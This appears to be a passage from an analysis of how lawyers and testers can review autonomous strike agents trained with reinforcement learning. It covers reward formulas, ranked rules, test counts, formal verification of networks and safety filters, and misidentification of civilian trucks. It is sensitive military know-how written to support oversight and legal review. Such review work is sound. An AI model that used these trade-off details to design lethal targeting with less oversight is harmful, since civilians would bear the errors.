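With all three targets available, the agent keeps A and B as candidates and strikes B. If A drives away, B becomes the best target, C is within five points of it, and the agent strikes C. The agent's choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is there, even though B and C haven't changed. A lawyer comparing the targets in pairs would also have trouble, because C is the better choice against B, and B against A, but A and C are too far apart for the rule to apply. The treaty does not resolve such cases. A reviewer can at least ask what tolerance the designers chose and test the agent with targets near its edge.

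### The specification and the trained policy

A reviewer has to check the written objective and the trained policy separately, because an agent can behave unlawfully after training on a lawful objective, or behave well after training on a badly written one.

Both kinds of mismatch have already occurred in research, and someone who read only the documents would have got both cases wrong. Källström and Heintz printed a reward formula that would have drawn an aircraft towards missiles, but their aircraft flew around the missiles. Skalse and colleagues made collision avoidance the first priority of the ranked agents they trained at a busy road junction, but those agents still crashed about as often as an agent acting at random.

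Checking the specification is mostly a lawyer's job, and involves asking which harms the objectives include, in what units, and whether a gain on one objective can offset a loss on another. Testers do most of the work of checking the policy, and their results apply only to the version they tested. Even the random starting point of training can determine whether a policy is safe, as it did for CONCORD's unconstrained learner.

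### One strike agent in four versions

In a hypothetical case, four suppliers each offer an agent that flies an uncrewed aircraft over a wide area for two hours, looking for mobile air defence radars and striking them without human approval. The four versions have the same sensors and weapons but different objectives. The reviewer would need each supplier to provide descriptions of the intended area and targets and of the simulator, including what it leaves out, as well as an exact record of the version tested. What else the reviewer would need depends on how the supplier set the objectives.

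The first version learned from a weighted sum:

reward = 10 × radars destroyed − 4 × own aircraft lost − 2 × civilian casualties

The reviewer should ask for the full reward formula, the discount factor, and the other values the engineers tried, with their reasons for rejecting them. Under the formula, a guaranteed kill is worth up to four civilian casualties, since a fifth brings the total score to zero. The formula also treats one aircraft as worth two civilians, so the agent may learn to fire from a safer distance even if that adds one civilian casualty. A commander may never have approved either trade-off.

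The formula contains no limits, so the reviewer has to choose some and have testers count casualties, own losses and broken orders separately. The average reward can't show whether the agent stays within those limits. The supplier should also train versions with, say, 1.5 and 2.5 points per casualty. If casualties jump between these versions, the agent is near a tipping point, and small errors in training could matter a great deal.

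In the second version, the user sets the weights. The reviewer needs the permitted range, the rank of the officer who may choose within it, and a table of results for each setting. Testers should check that more weight on civilian safety reduces harm, since de las Heras Molins and colleagues found a weight that tended to have the opposite effect.

With seven settings and five kinds of terrain, testers have 35 combinations to cover. To show that a combination meets a 5% limit, they need 59 missions without a violation, or 2,065 for all 35. But with so many tests, one or two bad combinations could pass by luck. To be 95% confident in all 35 together, testers would need 128 missions without a violation for each, or 4,480 in total.

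The third version has explicit limits, for example that at most one mission in a hundred may harm a civilian. The documents should state whether that limit applies to each kind of terrain or only to the average across terrains, and whether the agent learned to stay within it or a filter enforces it. If there is a filter, testers should run the agent in simulation with the filter off and count how often it breaks the limit. They should also report how bad the violations were and how often the agent attacked at all.

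Statistics for strict limits have to come from a simulator because they require more missions than can be flown for real. Showing that an agent meets a limit of one in a hundred takes 299 clean missions, and one in a thousand takes 2,995. The X-62A had made 21 real flights by September 2023, and a clean record over that many would show only that the true rate is probably below about 13%. The reviewer therefore also needs evidence that the simulator matches reality, such as a list of the differences between real flights and the same flights repeated in simulation.

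The fourth version ranks its rules: first, never select a protected object; second, minimise civilian harm among attacks of similar value; third, destroy radars. A lawyer can read this ranking quickly, but also needs the tolerances, the formal definition of each event that counts as a breach, and any penalties that the supplier computed from the ranking. The most revealing tests are ones where rules conflict or the top rule is hard to learn. Testers could also make some radars far more valuable and retrain the agent with the same penalties, to see whether it still follows the ranking.

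### When a change calls for a new review

According to the ICRC, states must review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function or affects its effects, including machine learning that changes how it selects or engages targets. The American directive also requires new tests after changes to a system, to confirm that its critical safety features still work. For the four versions, a workable scheme might look like this:

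| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| A user picks another setting within the tested range | No new review, but a record of who chose it and why |
| A user wants a setting outside that range | New tests and a new review |
| Engineers retrain with the same objectives | All tests again, and a new review if target selection or effects differ |
| Engineers change a fixed weight, loosen a limit or reorder the rules | New review of both specification and policy |
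| Engineers tighten a limit | All tests again, including harms the limit does not mention |
| The aircraft gets a new sensor or moves to a new region | New tests of target recognition and a new review |

A stricter limit on own losses could make the agent fire from farther away and miss more often. Changing the mission's reward in the fourth version also requires recalculating any penalties behind the ranking.

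Retraining will be the most frequent change to an agent, and a full legal review each time may be impractical. Testers could run the old and new policies on the same 10,000 recorded scenes and list every scene in which only one of them fires. If there are 40, a lawyer can read them all in an afternoon. This would direct the lawyer to the decisions that changed, but it would not prove the new policy safe, since the scenes may miss the situations in which it has become worse.

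An agent that keeps learning after launch doesn't fit this scheme, because no tester has seen the policy that will control its later strikes. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature. A reviewer could reasonably insist that learning stop before launch.

### What formal verification can prove

Tests sample situations, whereas formal verification aims to prove a statement about every situation in a defined range. To illustrate, take a tiny network with one input, x, between 0 and 2. Its output is

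max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

and the agent fires if the output exceeds 1.5. A quick method puts bounds on each part. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −1 and 2. That is correct but too loose to rule out firing. Splitting the range at x = 1 settles the question. Below 1, the output is x, which is at most 1. Above 1, it is x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1. The agent never fires.

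Each artificial neuron of this kind is either on or off, and for any fixed combination of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Verification programs avoid checking most of them by proving that many neurons cannot switch within the range in question.

The classic test case is a set of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of these networks and found counterexamples to others. Some of the proofs took hours, but current tools complete most of them in seconds.

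Those proofs concern one piece of advice at a time, and an agent can pass every check on its individual decisions and still be unsafe over a flight. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters, in which one piece of advice leads to the next. They found collisions even when the sensors were perfect, responses were instant and the other aircraft flew straight.

By 2025 the leading verification tools could handle networks with millions of parameters, but only for narrow questions, such as whether slight changes to an image can alter its label. Proofs about a network that steers a vehicle over time cover far smaller problems. Standard test cases have up to about a dozen variables, such as the position, speed and tilt of a small drone, and cover a few seconds of flight. CONCORD's policy takes 304 inputs, and its missions also depend on an enemy whose behaviour nobody can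 specify exactly. Proving that such an agent will spare civilians throughout a mission is far beyond current tools.

A filter that overrides an agent can be verified however large the agent's network is, because the proof covers only the filter and the aircraft. One common type, the control barrier function, limits how fast the aircraft may approach a danger. Let h be the distance to another aircraft minus the 500 feet that training rules require. The filter allows a closing speed of at most k × h. If k is 0.5 per second and the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart, h is 1,000 feet and they may close at 500 feet per second. At 700 feet apart, they may close at only 100 feet per second. The separation can approach 500 feet but never reach it, whatever the network commands.

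This proof assumes that the aircraft can slow or turn away quickly enough and that the other pilot acts only in ways the model covers. Two aircraft closing head-on at 1,200 miles per hour cover 1,760 feet per second, so the filter would have to step in when they are about 4,000 feet apart. The proof also assumes correct measurements. If the sensor overstates the distance by 100 feet, the aircraft can come within 400 feet of each other even if the filter works as designed.

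### When the agent mistakes a civilian for a target

All four versions of the strike agent depend on a program that recognises radar trucks. Suppose it detects 95% of them and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for radar trucks. Even with these low error rates, it could misidentify many civilian trucks if there are enough of them in the area.

| Area | Radar trucks flagged | Civilian trucks flagged | Share of flagged trucks that are civilian |
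|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 10 radar trucks, 90 civilian trucks | 9.5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Operation: 10 radar trucks, 990 civilian trucks | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |

In the operation, about half the trucks that the agents identify as radars belong to civilians. The agent with the weighted sum expects 10 points for each truck. The second agent estimates zero civilian harm, so the weight the user set has no effect. The third predicts that it will not exceed any limit, and the fourth detects no protected object among its options. All four fire, and their logs record successful missions with no violations.

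Better training can reduce the damage if the simulator includes realistic recognition errors and penalises the harm that actually results. The agent can then learn to hold fire or take a second look when the sensor readings are unclear. It can't learn this from a simulator that always gives it the true identity of each truck. But when a civilian truck and a radar truck produce the same readings, the agent has to treat them alike, because the readings are all it receives. At best it can act on how often such readings came from a radar truck in training. If that was 91% of the time, the agent would badly misjudge the risk in an area where the figure is 49%.

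A second look with the same camera may not help much, because a truck that resembles a radar from one side may still resemble one a minute later. A sensor that detects radar signals would help more, because a civilian truck does not emit them. However, an enemy could switch off its radars or set up decoys. The difficulty of identifying targets is one practical reason for the ICRC's proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature, which are usually easier to distinguish from civilian objects.

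The ICRC also expects users to understand how the sensors perform at night, in bad weather and against deliberate deception. A reviewer can ask for error rates under each condition, measured on vehicles the developers did not use for training. The reviewer also needs an estimate of how many civilian vehicles will be in the area, and that number can rise tenfold in a day when people flee a city.
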